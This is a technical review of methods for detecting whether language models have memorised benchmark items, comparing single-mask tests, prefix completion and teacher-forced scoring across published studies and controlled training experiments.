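Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) compare new questions with existing ones in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. They used their system, FLAME, which writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks, to make three benchmarks in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. They ran the option version on these and on three existing benchmarks: the machine-learning part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the finance benchmarks xFinBench and BizBench. To make it reasonable to require an exact match, they kept only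 questions whose options were numbers, mathematical expressions or at most five words long.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all restored far fewer options in the new benchmarks than in the existing ones. This gap is better evidence of exposure than a comparison with random guessing. The models still restored some options in the new questions, and Islam and colleagues suspect that those options follow a pattern. For example, if three options are 12, 24 and 48, then 36 is a sensible guess for the fourth.

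The old and new questions also differ in style and difficulty, so part of the gap may come from how predictable their options are. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. This probably made the gap smaller, because it could have helped both models guess the hidden options.

Islam and colleagues also showed the models only the options that came before the hidden one. This makes their test a kind of prefix completion, in which the text is cut at a single point and the model has to predict an answer option.

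### Probes for surprising words

A name cloze needs text that contains names, which rules out most benchmark questions. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) instead hides the words that are hardest to predict. For example, it hides "radar" in a passage about two people who hear a knock at the door and sit still "with our radar humming".

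A small reference model, BERT, estimates how surprising each word is in its context. A small model was chosen because it is less likely to have memorised the passage. Surprise is measured both as the negative logarithm of the word's probability and as its rank, meaning the number of words to which BERT assigns a higher probability. The two measures can give different results. For example, if BERT gives one alternative nearly all the probability and ranks the true word second, the true word is improbable, but a guesser has only one more probable word to rule out.

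They then hide the selected words one at a time and ask the target model to restore each one. An optional filter first discards any word that small instruction-tuned models can restore when given the same task. They count a book passage as memorised only if the target model restores at least two words, so that one lucky guess does not decide the result.

To test how well this works on a benchmark, they used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and published after GPT-3.5's training cutoff. They tested GPT-3.5 before and after fine-tuning it on GPQA. They also ran the word version of Testset Slot Guessing, in which ChatGPT picks an informative word to hide.

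| Method of choosing the hidden words | Restored before fine-tuning | Restored after fine-tuning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative words picked by ChatGPT | 38.8% | 88.8% | 50.0 |
| Low probability | 17.0% | 89.5% | 72.6 |
| Many likelier alternatives | 12.3% | 66.1% | 53.8 |
| Low probability, with filter | 6.6% | 84.8% | 78.2 |
| Many likelier alternatives, with filter | 7.3% | 78.6% | 71.4 |

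GPT-3.5 restored 39% of the informative words in questions it had very probably never seen. In the MMLU study, five of the six models restored between 50% and 62% of the question words. Subtracting one rate from the other would be wrong because the studies used different models, benchmarks and methods of choosing words. Still, given the GPT-3.5 result, a large part of the MMLU result could be guesswork.

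The filter does not remove every easy word. Ravichander and colleagues found slight evidence of contamination on ARC-Challenge, where GPT-4 restored 14% of the 51 words that passed the filter. One of their examples is "photosynthesis", from a question about what is produced during it. A pupil who had never seen the question could guess the word. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 restored about 1% of the filtered words.

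### Both kinds of test on the same passages

Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *OWL*. They ran a name cloze and a prefix completion on 1,594 English passages from 20 well-known English novels. Half of the passages were no longer than 49 tokens. For the name cloze, they hid a character's name and sampled the passages so that no character dominated, because a model that recognises *Alice in Wonderland* could otherwise do well by answering "Alice" every time. For the prefix completion, they gave the model the first half of the passage and asked it to write the rest.

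They scored the completions with ChrF++, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. As a control, they ran both tests on novels from 2024, which were too new for the models to have seen. The control figures combine the results from all the models tested.

| Model and books | Name cloze | Prefix completion (ChrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, well-known novels | 8.5% | 22.3 |
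| Llama 3.1 70B, well-known novels | 23.3% | 25.4 |
| All models, novels from 2024 | 1.5% | 18.7 |

Both scores are higher for the well-known novels than for the new ones, and higher for the larger model. But the name cloze separates the cases much more clearly. Its score nearly triples between the two Llama models, while the completion score rises by about three points. The completion score is already 18.7 for an unseen novel, because any two pieces of English prose share some short sequences.

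Some of this difference comes from how Srivastava and colleagues ran the completion test. The prefix was short, at half of a 49-token passage, and Carlini and colleagues extracted far more text with long prefixes. The completions were also free-running, meaning the model continued from its own output, so an early mistake can throw off the rest. The experiment did not try several prefix lengths or use teacher forcing, so it is little evidence of how a full progressive test would have done.

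Knowing a book without having memorised its exact wording also helps a model on the name cloze. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated the passages into six languages for which they could find no published translation of the novels. GPT-4o still restored 6.3% of the names, although those sentences could not have been in its training data. When the researchers shuffled the words of the English passages, accuracy fell by about 12 points but stayed well above zero. A model can often recognise a story from its vocabulary and then name a likely character. A test of benchmark memorisation needs to exclude this kind of success, because a model could likewise fill in a masked word in an exam question by knowing the subject.

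Ravichander and colleagues compared the methods on about 8,000 passages, half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. They treated the popular books as memorised, so precision is the share of flagged passages that come from those books, and recall is the share of passages from those books that the test flags. Flagging at random gives a precision of about 50%.

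On GPT-4, prefix completion from the first 50 words had 57% precision and 64% recall. Hiding names gave 82% precision and 75% recall, and hiding improbable words gave 82% and 62%. The famous characters in the popular books probably helped the name test, but the test with improbable words did almost as well.

The results for Llama-2-70B matter more for open-weight models. Hiding improbable words achieved only 65% precision and 8.5% recall. Testers can also read Llama-2-70B's token probabilities, and a score based on the passage's perplexity achieved 97% precision and 10% recall. Using only the 5% of tokens with the lowest probabilities raised precision to 99.5%. Ravichander and colleagues recommend methods that use token probabilities wherever they are available. The single-mask tests did better than a free-running completion, but worse than scores that use the same kind of information as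 teacher forcing.

Their third comparison used 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and 100 newer CNN articles. On GPT-4, hiding surprising words had a precision of 65%, compared with 47% for prefix completion. On GPT-3.5, prefix completion was more precise, at 60% compared with 54%. On the books, each method identified some memorised text that the others missed.

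A later comparison was less encouraging for both methods. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Chamezopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested six models on passages of about 500 characters from scientific papers and Wikipedia. They assumed that the models had seen the passages from 2020 but not those from after their training data ended. Llama 3.1 70B restored the hidden name in 48% of the older papers and 39% of the newer ones, and in 70% of the older Wikipedia passages and 66% of the newer ones.

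The prefix test counted a passage as seen if the completion shared a common subsequence of at least 20 tokens with the true remainder, which was about 37 tokens long. For Llama 3.1 70B, it flagged 1% of the older papers and none of the newer ones, along with 6% of the older Wikipedia passages and 3% of the newer ones. Neither method could reliably distinguish old text from new, because the name test gave many false alarms and the prefix test flagged almost nothing.

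Unlike Chang and colleagues, Janicki and colleagues allowed other names in the passage, which give the model useful clues. When they hid all the names at once, GPT-4o restored 32% of those in the newer papers, compared with 50% when names were hidden one at a time. The Wikipedia comparison has a further weakness, because the newer passages come from later versions of the same articles. Most of these texts are also far less well known than *Alice in Wonderland*, so the models may not have memorised them.

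### Strengths and weaknesses of the two designs

A single-mask test produces one hit or miss per item, but a hit on one rare word can be better evidence of memorisation than a match on ten mostly predictable words. Suppose the test hides the "39" in the earlier item about a baker who "sells 39 of them before noon". If a model that has never seen the item restores the number 2% of the time, and one that has memorised it does so 95% of the time, a correct answer is almost 48 times as likely from the second model. In the earlier example, the whole ten-word remainder was only 19 times as probable under the model that had memorised most of it.

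The tester has to hide the right word, however. If the blank replaces "rolls" in the baker's final question, any competent reader can fill it in. If it replaces a word the model fails to reproduce, such as "still" for Model B, the test misses the memorisation. A prefix completion covers every word after the cut, so it depends less on any one of them. Hiding many words in turn gives similar coverage, but each word needs a separate query, whereas a single pass gives all the teacher-forced predictions.

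Text after the gap makes guessing easier. After "A baker fills 6", the next word could be "trays", "bags", "orders" or many other things. If "8 rolls each" is also visible, the word must be some kind of container. In prefix completion, the model doesn't see this later text. Seeing it may also help a model recognise something it has memorised, and the two effects can't be separated using a test score. In the OWL experiment, accuracy on the English name cloze rose from about 9% on passages of up to 50 tokens to 33% on passages of over 100 tokens.

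Neither design has a chance rate that a tester can work out in advance. Names in fiction come closest, with 1.5% on the novels from 2024, but question words are much easier to guess. The rate also depends on the model. In Janicki and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo restored 30% of the names in the newer papers and GPT-4o restored 50%. A stronger model can therefore appear to have memorised more when it is only better at guessing. The remedy, as with prefix completion, is to run the test with the same model on new items of the same kind.

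The two designs are vulnerable to different kinds of guessing. In a single-mask test, the missing text is often a fact, such as the name of a chemical process, which a model may supply from general knowledge of the subject. That knowledge helps less in prefix completion, because the model must reproduce a particular wording and the same question can be phrased in many ways. However, prefix completion is more vulnerable to correct guesses of stock phrases and formulaic endings.

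The strongest practical argument for single-mask tests is that they don't require access to the model's word probabilities. Chang and colleagues chose a name cloze test partly because OpenAI did not share these probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the time. Asking for one missing word also suits chat models, which may refuse to continue a known text. But the model must be able to follow the instruction, and Ravichander and colleagues expect their method to work well only on large instruction-tuned models. Llama-2-70B restored about seven times as many surprising words as the 7B version.

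Prefix completion suits a small base model better than a single-mask test does, because the model can continue a text without instructions. On any open-weight model, a tester can also keep much of the mask's advantage by running the whole item under teacher forcing and separately scoring the words to which a reference model assigns low probability.

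## Which models can be tested, and under what conditions

Teacher forcing requires more access to a model than any other version of the test. The tester needs the probability of every token in the supplied text, including tokens the model would not have generated. Next-token accuracy also requires the model's top choice at each position.

Free-running completion needs only an interface that continues raw text, without access to probabilities. The interface must pass the prefix to the model unchanged and should allow greedy decoding so that the result is repeatable.

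If a model is available only as a chatbot, the tester can still ask it to continue the text, as Golchin and Surdeanu did with GPT-4. The result then depends partly on whether the model follows the request.

### What the interfaces offer in late 2026

In vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, the prompt_logprobs setting returns a log-probability for each input token, as vLLM's *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains.

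The standard log-probability option in OpenAI's interface, which other providers have copied, covers only tokens that the model generates. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* lists log-probabilities for the input as a vLLM extension. A tester without input log-probabilities can partly make up for them by sending a prefix, requesting one token, recording it, adding the true token to the prefix and repeating. This measures next-token accuracy, but it takes one query per token and works only where the interface continues raw text.

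Closed models increasingly don't offer raw continuation. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its Completions interface, which continued whatever text it received, "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later listed shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for older completion models, including davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. By November, these models were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

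With the prefill feature in Anthropic's interface, the user writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues directly from it. This is close to raw continuation, but Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes a prefill, so a tester can only ask for the continuation in a chat. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model's reasoning mode is always on and users should leave out the temperature setting, which a tester would normally set to zero for greedy decoding.

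| Class of model | Examples | Token-by-token scoring | Free-running completion | Request in a chat | Public training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Pythia, OLMo, Hubble | Yes | Yes | Instruction-tuned versions only | Yes |
| Open-weight base | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | Unreliable | No |
| Open-weight instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Yes | Yes, without the chat template | Yes, but it may refuse | No |
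| Closed, behind an interface | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5 Mini | Usually no | Rarely | Yes, but it may refuse | No |

Base models are the easiest to test. If a developer releases both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, both are worth testing, because strong recall in the base model points to a leak during pre-training, while recall only in the tuned version points to a later leak. Even when a model is available, the result may not be informative, since a distilled model may show little recall of a benchmark that influenced its training.

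The limits on closed models apply only to outsiders, since the models' developers can run every version of the test. Outsiders can still use single-mask tests, which work through a chat interface.

### A completion test on closed models

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, ran a completion test on three closed models through chat requests. Their benchmark has 3,466 questions with images, taken from Korean civil-service, technical and vocational exams and academic Olympiads. They gave each model the image and the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest. They used only questions longer than 150 tokens, because shorter ones often open with standard instructions that reveal little about the question itself.

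They ran the test once without a hint and once with the exam's name and year as a hint. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how closely each continuation matched the original, from 0 to 100, and labelled refusals and hallucinations. The ranges below cover all four question sources, with and without the hint.

| Model | Refusals | Hallucinations | Average match (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 95–100% | 0–3% | 0–0.7 |
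| Gemini 3 Pro | 79–100% | 0–17% | 0–2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16–50% | 36–77% | 6.5–18.6 |

Lee and colleagues find no strong evidence that memorised questions drive the models' scores, but say they can't rule out exposure to the exams. The results are also only weak evidence that the models have not memorised the questions, mainly because of the refusals. A model may refuse because it can't continue the text, or because its developer trained it not to reproduce exam papers or guess at missing text. GPT-5 Mini refused so often that the test hardly measured its memory.

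Refusals also obscure the effect of the hint. On the Olympiad questions, Gemini 3 Flash's average match rose only from 10.5 to 10.9 with the hint, while its refusal rate rose from 23% to 38%. Assuming refusals scored zero, its average on the questions it attempted rose from about 13.6 to 17.5. The same calculation gives a rise from 19.5 to 22.0 on the technical exams, almost no change on the civil-service exams and a small fall on the vocational ones. These differences are too small to show memorisation, and the model may have attempted different questions each time, but they weaken the argument that a memorised benchmark would have shown a clearer benefit from the hint.

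The test also included no new questions in the same style for comparison, so it is unclear what rating a good guess would get. A model could have a low average despite reproducing a few questions almost perfectly. The test used one short prefix, although models often need a longer one to reproduce memorised text.

Results also depend on which questions are tested. Lee and colleagues started with about 68,000 questions and removed every one that any of four models, including two earlier Gemini models, answered correctly. This made the benchmark harder, but it probably also removed many questions whose answers Gemini models had memorised, so the result provides little evidence about the original exams.

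Lee and colleagues also evaluated open-weight models, including Qwen3-VL, on the benchmark, but did not run the completion test on them. Teacher forcing would have avoided refusals on those models. Repeating the test on GPT-5 Mini will soon be difficult because OpenAI plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026.

### The effect of a chat template

With an open-weight model, the tester can choose whether to use the chat template. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* compares the two options on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For about 50,000 web passages from the Pile, the researchers calculated the probability of the 32 tokens that followed each prefix. They did this once with the prefix and those tokens as continuous plain text, and once with the prefix as the user's message and the tokens as the start of the assistant's reply.

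The template substantially lowered measured memorisation in all three models and at every prefix length. Each model's weights were the same with and without the template, so the drop came from the format. In the original passage, the remainder directly follows the prefix. The template inserts a marker between them, and the model has learned to follow that marker with a reply.

A low score from a closed chatbot is not comparable with a low score from an open-weight model that received plain text, because the closed model might have scored much higher without the chat template.

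The template could have the opposite effect if a benchmark leaked into the instruction-tuning data. The question would probably have been in the user's message and the answer in the assistant's reply, so a test of whether the model had memorised the *answer* should use the same format. For an instruction-tuned model with unknown training data, it makes sense to run the test with and without the template and report both results.

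### Other text before the item

Instructions, example questions or a benchmark's name can also change the score. The same experiment measured this by placing a document before the prefix. A search program picked the most closely related document from a collection of about 68,000 in one condition and the least related in another. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the log-probability of its 32 target tokens was above −16, or an average probability of about 0.61 per token.

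| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable with no added text | 116 | 659 |
| Extractable after a related document | 95 | 672 |
| Extractable after an unrelated document | 106 | 665 |

The totals change only modestly, but they don't show which passages became or stopped being extractable. Of the passages extractable with no added text, after a related document, or both, 72% were extractable in both conditions with the short prefix and 91% with the long prefix. Most passages that changed status had been close to the threshold.

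Putting retrieved text before the prefix greatly changed the log-probability of a few passages. Llama 3 assigned the next lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" a log-probability of −21.2 after a 32-token prefix alone. When the prefix followed retrieved text that began with a question about a word for someone who loves silence, the log-probability rose to −8.8, making the true continuation about 250,000 times as probable. The log-probability of standard text from a business directory fell from −2.9 to −49.6 after a question about plotting statistical results.

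A tester who adds an instruction or a benchmark's name to the prompt in a progressive test should add the same text for the new items used as a baseline. Graded scores also help, because a threshold can make a small change in a passage's score look like a large one.

### Where the prefix starts

Benchmark questions often appear in the middle of a longer file in training data, but testers usually give the model a question alone. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* that this difference can greatly reduce recall.

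Researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, mostly from educational web pages. About 2% of the data came from public-domain books, in passages of 8,192 tokens that exactly filled the models' context window, the most text a model can process at once. They repeated some passages up to 128 times. After training, they had the models continue prefixes taken from different points in these passages.

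Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times in its training data. Recall fell sharply when the prefix started even 64 or 128 tokens into the passage. Longer prefixes improved recall from these later starting points, but never to the level reached from the opening.

In the two smaller models, recall from the opening of a passage was best with short prefixes of around 50 tokens and worsened as the prefix grew, contrary to the usual finding that longer prefixes reveal more memorisation. The 8B model performed well at all prefix lengths. A flat or falling curve in a progressive test is therefore not always evidence against memorisation.

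The opening words seem to act as the cue, rather than the special beginning-of-document token at the start of each passage. When Xu and colleagues retrained the 1B model with that token masked, recall from the opening hardly changed, and recall from later starting points improved slightly.

In another experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated passage with randomly chosen text from other books, so the repeated text began deep in the context window. The table compares the two arrangements for the 8B model, using prefixes and remainders of 500 tokens.

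| Position of the repeated text in training | Copies | ROUGE-L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the window | 1 | 0.185 | 16.1 |
| Opening of the window | 128 | 0.965 | 1.01 |
| 4,000 tokens in | 1 | 0.176 | 82.2 |
| 4,000 tokens in | 128 | 0.181 | 3.6 |

Unrelated passages have a ROUGE-L of about 0.18, so the free-running completions of the deeper text showed no sign of memorisation even after 128 copies. Xu and colleagues therefore propose moving sensitive text deeper into the window to prevent models from reproducing it. But perplexity, which is measured with teacher forcing, fell from 82.2 to 3.6, so the repeated text had become much more predictable. A tester who could see only the model's completions would have missed this.

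It is uncertain how far these results apply to benchmark questions. The books were much longer than exam questions, and each repeated passage always began at the same point in the window. Copies of a benchmark on the web can appear at many positions. A question at the start of its own web page may be easier to recall than the same question halfway down a list.

A tester who knows the order of questions in the public file can put the preceding questions before the prefix to recreate the likely training context. Those questions also give the model examples of the benchmark's style, which makes guessing easier, so new items need similar questions before them.

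### Comparing models with different tokenisers

Scores per token are not comparable between models that split text differently, as Dudy and Bedrick argue. Suppose the next number in a word problem is 1250, which one model's tokeniser splits into four single digits and another's splits into "125" and "0". Under teacher forcing, both models rank the wrong token first at the start of the number and get the rest right, and both give the whole number a probability of 1/16. Yet the first model's accuracy per token is 75% and the second's is 50%, and their geometric mean probabilities per token are 1/2 and 1/4.

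| Score for "1250" | Four tokens | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 2 | 4 |
| Log-probability of the number | −2.77 | −2.77 |
| Log-probability per character | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The first model scores better on accuracy and perplexity, although both models predicted the number equally well. Arithmetic benchmarks contain many numbers, so such differences can add up over a whole test.

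Tokenisers also affect where the test begins and ends, because a prefix or remainder of 32 tokens contains more text in a model whose tokens are longer. In the experiment on added text, 116 passages were extractable from Llama 3, 87 from OLMo 2 and 44 from Falcon with the shortest prefix and no added text. These figures do not show that Llama 3 memorises most, because the models' training data differed and the same number of tokens can cover different amounts of text in each model. Comparing the same model with and without added text avoids both problems.

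To compare models, a tester should cut each item at the same character and divide the log-probability of the remainder by its number of characters. Next-token accuracy has no equally simple correction, but the tester can count whole words instead of tokens, as Dudy and Bedrick do. Comparing each model's score with its own baseline on new items removes some of the remaining difference, because the same tokeniser affects both scores.

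The prefix should end at a token boundary. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so a prefix that ends with a space can split the text in a way the model rarely saw in training. The model may then predict the next token poorly even if it has memorised the item. Ending the prefix just before the space usually avoids this.

### Masked models

Progressive-prefix completion suits models that predict text from left to right. Bidirectional masked models such as BERT learn to restore hidden words from the text on both sides, so a single-mask test matches their training much better. Researchers have made BERT generate text, but *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* (Xia, Sedova and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as low quality.

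Masked language models have no exact equivalent of token-by-token scoring either. A tester can hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities, but each prediction also uses the tokens that come later. The total is therefore not the log-probability of the text, and the tester can't compare it with a left-to-right model's score.

Fine-tuning can make even the ordinary mask test impossible. Xia and colleagues studied six masked models that other researchers had fine-tuned to label the names of people, places and organisations. This fine-tuning replaces the part of the model that predicts words with one that outputs only labels, so the model can no longer fill in a masked word.

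Instead, they inserted names into sentences such as "MASK is a talented artist" and measured how confidently the model labelled them. They compared the names in pairs, with one name from the fine-tuning data and one that was not. The memorisation score was the share of pairs in which the model was more confident about the name from the fine-tuning data, so 50% meant no sign of memorisation.

One study tried 400 sentences for each type of name. On one model, the best and worst sentences gave scores 24.5 percentage points apart. Removing words from the sentences to make them more or less effective widened the largest gap to 51.3 points. A test that uses only one sentence could therefore show strong memorisation or almost none in the same model, depending on the sentence.

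## Experiments in which exposure is known

When a completion test suggests that a released model has memorised a benchmark item, outsiders usually cannot check whether the item was in its training data. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on chosen text and then testing whether that text can be detected. They know which items were in the training data, in what form and how often, so they can count the test's correct and incorrect results. Most of these experiments fine-tune an already trained model, which takes little compute. A few add the text during pre-training, when test items copied from the web would normally enter.

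### The surprise curve of a familiar question

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *LogProber*, score every token of a question under teacher forcing. They expect a model to recognise a memorised text after a few words and then predict the rest with near certainty. They plot the running total of the log-probabilities, which drops over the first few tokens of a memorised text and then flattens, but keeps dropping on an unfamiliar text. They illustrate the difference with the opening line of Dante's *Divine Comedy* and a paraphrase of it.

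Their Safe Score turns the flatness of the curve into one number:

1. Take each token's surprise, which is its log-probability without the minus sign.
2. Sort the surprises from smallest to largest.
3. Add them up one by one, keeping a running total.
4. Sum the running totals, which gives the area under the sorted curve, and divide by the number of tokens.
5. Take the natural logarithm.

The paper's prose and pseudocode differ slightly on the order of sorting and adding, but these steps give the curve the paper describes, which starts flat and changes most at the end. A low score means the model predicted the text easily. Yax and colleagues treat an item as probably contaminated if it scores below 1. The table shows the steps for two invented texts of five tokens.

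| Step | Memorised text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in reading order | 3.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.5 |
| Sorted | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |
| Running total | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 3.8 | 1.0, 2.5, 4.5, 7.0, 10.0 |
| Sum of running totals ÷ 5 | 1.04 | 5.00 |
| Safe Score | 0.04 | 1.61 |

Sorting matters because the first word of a text is hard to predict even if the model has memorised what follows. If the words were left in reading order, the first word's surprise of 3.0 would count in all five running totals, and the area for the unfamiliar text would be less than twice that for the memorised one. After sorting, that surprise counts only in the last total, and the area for the unfamiliar text is almost five times as large.

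The score also depends on length. If one text is twice as long as another and has the same mix of surprises, its score is about 0.69 higher. A fixed threshold of 1 therefore suits questions of similar length better than a benchmark with mixed lengths. Yax and colleagues acknowledge that the score is hard to interpret without other texts for comparison.

They first tried it on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, and the reader has to work out the price of the ball. Psychologists and web forum users have quoted these puzzles for years. For comparison, the researchers used seven new puzzles with the same logic, such as one about a scarf and a hat, that were published after Llama 1 7B was trained. That model's average Safe Score was −0.40 on the old puzzles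 and 2.64 on the new ones.

This comparison assumes that the old puzzles were in the training data, so the researchers also created a known leak. They fine-tuned the same model on 52,000 ordinary instructions together with ten copies of each new puzzle and its answer. Three passes through the data exposed the model to each puzzle 30 times. The average score on the new puzzles was 2.98 for a control version fine-tuned on the ordinary instructions alone, and −0.83 for the version that had seen the puzzles. The two versions differed only in the leaked puzzles, so the leak must have caused the drop. However, seven puzzles is a small sample, and seeing a puzzle 30 times in a short fine-tuning run is much stronger exposure than seeing a stray copy in pre-training.

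### Training on the question or on the answer

Training changes a model's weights to make certain tokens more probable, and a developer can choose which tokens. Yax and colleagues used this choice to create three kinds of leak with the same puzzles.

| Tokens the model learned to predict | Safe Score | Accuracy on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Low, so flagged | High |
| Question only | Low, so flagged | No increase |
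| Answer only | High, so not flagged | High |

In answer-only training, the model receives the question as input but learns to predict only the answer. It gets no better at predicting the question's wording, so a completion test on the question will not reveal the exposure. Instruction tuning commonly works this way, so a benchmark can leak into instruction data and raise the model's score without the test detecting it.

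Training a model on questions alone is like training it on a web page that quotes a puzzle without solving it. The completion test detects that the model has memorised the wording, but the model has no answer to recall, and the training doesn't improve its performance on the puzzle.

Testing the answer can fail in a different way, because a capable model may be certain of an answer it has never seen. Yax and colleagues showed this with CDD, a method that generates many answers to a question and flags the question if they are nearly identical. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned model on 100 MMLU test questions with their answers, using 100 copies of each, and held out another 100 questions. CDD flagged every question in both groups. They had cut every answer to a single character, so a model that was confident of the right letter gave the same answer almost every time.

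LogProber flagged none of the questions left out of the training data. The number of leaked questions it found depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The same experiment was also run on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Learning rate | Leaked MMLU items found | Leaked BigCodeBench items found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.00005 | 95% | 99% |
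| 0.000005 | 13% | 1% |

The model was trained on each leaked item 500 times at every learning rate, so the number of exposures alone does not determine whether a completion test will detect a leak. At the lowest rate, CDD still found 97% of the leaked programming items, although about a third of the items it flagged were false alarms. Yax and colleagues suggest that the first few words of a question gave the model too little context to recognise it, but that the model could recall the answer when given the whole question.

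This setup resembles ordinary training less than the puzzle experiment did. Copies of the leaked items made up half of the training examples, and few questions would appear 500 times in a real fine-tuning run. The near-perfect results at the higher learning rates therefore show how well the method can work under favourable conditions.

### Memorised text with scattered errors

Natural text is partly predictable, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from memory. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings of letters, with one token per letter. In the main experiments, the strings were 1,024 tokens long and the model saw the same string up to 100 times. If the string uses all 26 letters equally often, a model that has not memorised it can predict only about 4% of the tokens.

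Next-token accuracy rose in two phases. The model first learned which letters the string contained, and its accuracy levelled off at the rate expected from guessing among them. With a two-letter alphabet, this plateau is at 50%, although the model has not yet memorised anything about the order. Pythia-1B reached the plateau after about eight passes, then began to learn which letter came at each position. A model trained on benchmark questions can similarly learn their style and so better predict all such questions, including ones it has never seen. A rise in accuracy after training is therefore not enough to show that the model memorised a particular item.

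Speicher and colleagues then applied Carlini and colleagues' rule, which requires 50 correct tokens in a row. At each position, they gave the model everything before it and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. For a 26-letter string, Pythia-1B failed this check at almost every position until the 25th pass. By then, it was already predicting more than 90% of the tokens correctly.

The rule failed because the remaining errors were scattered through the string, and one error disqualifies every 50-token stretch that contains it. The model learned the tokens in almost random order. The correlation between a token's position and the pass on which the model learned it was mostly between −0.1 and 0.1. Speicher and colleagues conclude that tests should measure memorisation token by token.

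In a benchmark question, errors would cluster at names, numbers and unusual words, leaving longer stretches of easy text between them. The experiment therefore shows that a strict rule can miss almost complete memorisation, but not how often this happens with real questions.

The training was also unusual because the model saw the same string at every step. To make it more realistic, the researchers placed the string among up to 63 passages of Wikipedia text in each batch, or inside a longer passage. The model memorised the string more slowly but went through the same two phases. The string still appeared at every step, whereas copies of a leaked question in pre-training may be billions of tokens apart.

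They also tested how much context the model needed. After 30 passes through a 26-letter string, Pythia-1B could predict most tokens from the preceding 5–10% of the string when they replaced the earlier text with random letters from the same alphabet. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the earlier text altogether. A model can therefore fail on a short prefix because it lacks cues about the kind of text it is reading, even if it has memorised the words that come next.

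### Test sets inserted into pre-training

Inserting test items into pre-training takes more compute but is closer to an accidental leak, because the items appear among ordinary web text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with the MATH test set in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which accuracy jumped at around a hundred copies. Their models had between 34 and 344 million parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

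Besides accuracy, they measured the average surprise per token of the reference solution when the model had the problem in front of it. This is a teacher-forced completion test with the problem as the prefix and the solution as the remainder. They fitted a curve to the results from models of different sizes to estimate how low the surprise could go with unlimited compute:

surprise = E + C₀ × (training compute)^(−α)

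E is the limit that the curve approaches. It was 3.594 for models trained without the test set and 0.0347 for those trained with 316 copies, which correspond to average probabilities of about 3% and 97% per token. The earlier finding about a single copy is based on the first limit, since almost all the models trained with one copy already had a surprise below 3.594.

Some of the effect of a single copy may come from learning how MATH solutions are usually written, rather than from memorising particular solutions. The test set has 5,000 problems with solutions in a distinctive style, and most of the other training text was general web prose. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also raised the probability that models with fewer than ten copies assigned to the test solutions, which supports this explanation. Holding back half of the test set would have separated the two effects.

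The scale is far smaller than that of commercial models. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so one copy made up 0.02% of its data and a hundred copies made up 2%. Wei and colleagues put Llama 3's training data at 15 trillion tokens, where one copy's share would be about 2,200 times smaller.

For their Hubble models, the researchers inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, the model trained on the larger set memorised less on nearly every task, which shows that a text's share of the training data matters. But the 8-billion-parameter models memorised text after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones. Commercial models use more data and more parameters, which have opposite effects on memorisation, so the threshold of a hundred copies does not carry over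 to them.

Hubble has the strongest design of these experiments. Each model trained on inserted text has a matching model trained without it. The researchers randomly assigned each benchmark question to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these levels for small benchmarks. Without random assignment, the questions with many copies might have been easier to predict anyway. The questions with zero copies serve as true negatives from the same benchmark, which testers of released models rarely have. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so the copy counts should be close to correct.

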